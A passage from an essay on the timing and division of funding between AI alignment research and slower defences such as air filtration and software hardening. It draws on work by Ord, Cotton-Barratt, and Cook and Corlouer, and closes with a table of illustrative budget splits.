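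In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explains why direct research may be better done later. People foresee distant problems poorly, so early researchers may work on the wrong problem, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done closer to the danger. Work that finds a better direction, trains people or brings in more of them should come earlier, since its benefits build up. So should research with many steps that depend on one another, though he was less sure how early. Experts at the time expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. Many people now expect it sooner, so poor foresight should reduce the value of today's research by less.

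For alignment, this reasoning suggests paying early for benchmarks, oversight methods and people who can supervise AI researchers, and saving some money for when AI can do more of the work. If the 7-and-3 example is extended so that AI assistance makes each unit of alignment five times as productive, the best split moves only to about 7.3 and 2.7, because returns still diminish. The timing changes much more, because spending on slow defences should come first and much of the alignment spending should wait.

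Late spending on safety research shouldn't be left to the last few weeks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a developer could use its computing power during a takeoff. One rule moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start, and customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received. This rule came within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule tested, which could also take computing power from capabilities research. The comparison favours doing safety work early, even once takeoff has begun.

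Saving money is also risky, because AI may arrive before the money is spent. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord estimates about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. He means AI that could take over if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of technological progress. On that estimate, a defence that takes five years to build has 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to be ready in time. Alignment money saved for five years has the same chance of being too late, so saving it is worthwhile only if it would then do at least 1.25 times as much good as it would now.

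These figures depend heavily on the forecast. Ord's median year is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He cites Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. If that is also when the danger arrives, a five-year defence programme begun in 2026 will probably not finish in time. Kokotajlo should therefore prefer measures that work within a year or two, such as faster patching, even if filters would protect people for longer.

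Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for giving early scenarios more weight than their probability alone justifies. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each additional contribution does more good. Using rough guesses from a few colleagues, he estimated that direct work on early AI was worth about three times as much as on later AI. But when he counted only the future work that present work would attract, work on the later scenarios was worth more. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at early AI is more concrete and more neglected, but he recommends a balance because nobody knows which scenario is coming.

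Cook and Corlouer also favour faster spending. They estimated that funders should spend 5% to 35% of their capital each year. The actual rate was at most about 3%. Their highest estimate was for the case where AGI is expected around 2030 and the safety problem is hard.

They found that a warning shortly before AGI would be very valuable. The outcome improved by 36% if funders could use a tenth of their money in the last six months, and by 56% if they could use a fifth of it over the last year. Such a warning would help the two efforts unequally, because a funder could quickly buy computing power for automated alignment research, and perhaps for finding software flaws, but could not fit filters in millions of buildings in time. This is another reason to buy slow defences now and keep the reserve for work that can expand quickly.

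The division of a budget also depends on how long each defense lasts. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish between permanently removing a dangerous option, which protects against attackers of any strength, and detection, which defenders have to keep rebuilding as attackers improve. Air filters are closer to the first kind of defense and software scanning to the second. A funder can therefore buy filters years ahead but has to keep paying for patching until the danger has passed.

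The table lists the splits of the 10 units, ignoring timing. "Equal returns" means m = 1/(1 + A) and d = 1/(1 + H). "Stronger alignment" means m is proportional to 1/(1 + A)² instead.

| Conditions (invented numbers) | Type of interaction | Alignment | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit removes a fixed proportion, 20% for alignment and 10% for hardening | Substitutes | 10 | 0 |
| Stronger alignment | Substitutes | 7 | 3 |
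| Stronger alignment, with 4 extra units of past alignment work | Substitutes | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Stronger alignment, and a survived attack does 10% of the damage of a catastrophe | Substitutes | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Equal returns | Substitutes | 5 | 5 |
| Equal returns, but hardening is useless in half of all cases | Substitutes | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Equal returns, but hardening is more likely to work the more alignment there is | Complements for the first unit of alignment, then substitutes | 7 | 3 |
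| Hardening only buys time, half a year per team | Complements until research removes 63% of the risk, then substitutes | 8 | 2 |
| Hardening only buys time, a quarter of a year per team | Complements until research removes 63% of the risk, then substitutes | 10 | 0 |
| Hardening buys a quarter of a year per team and also stops some attacks | Substitutes | 6.5 | 3.5 |
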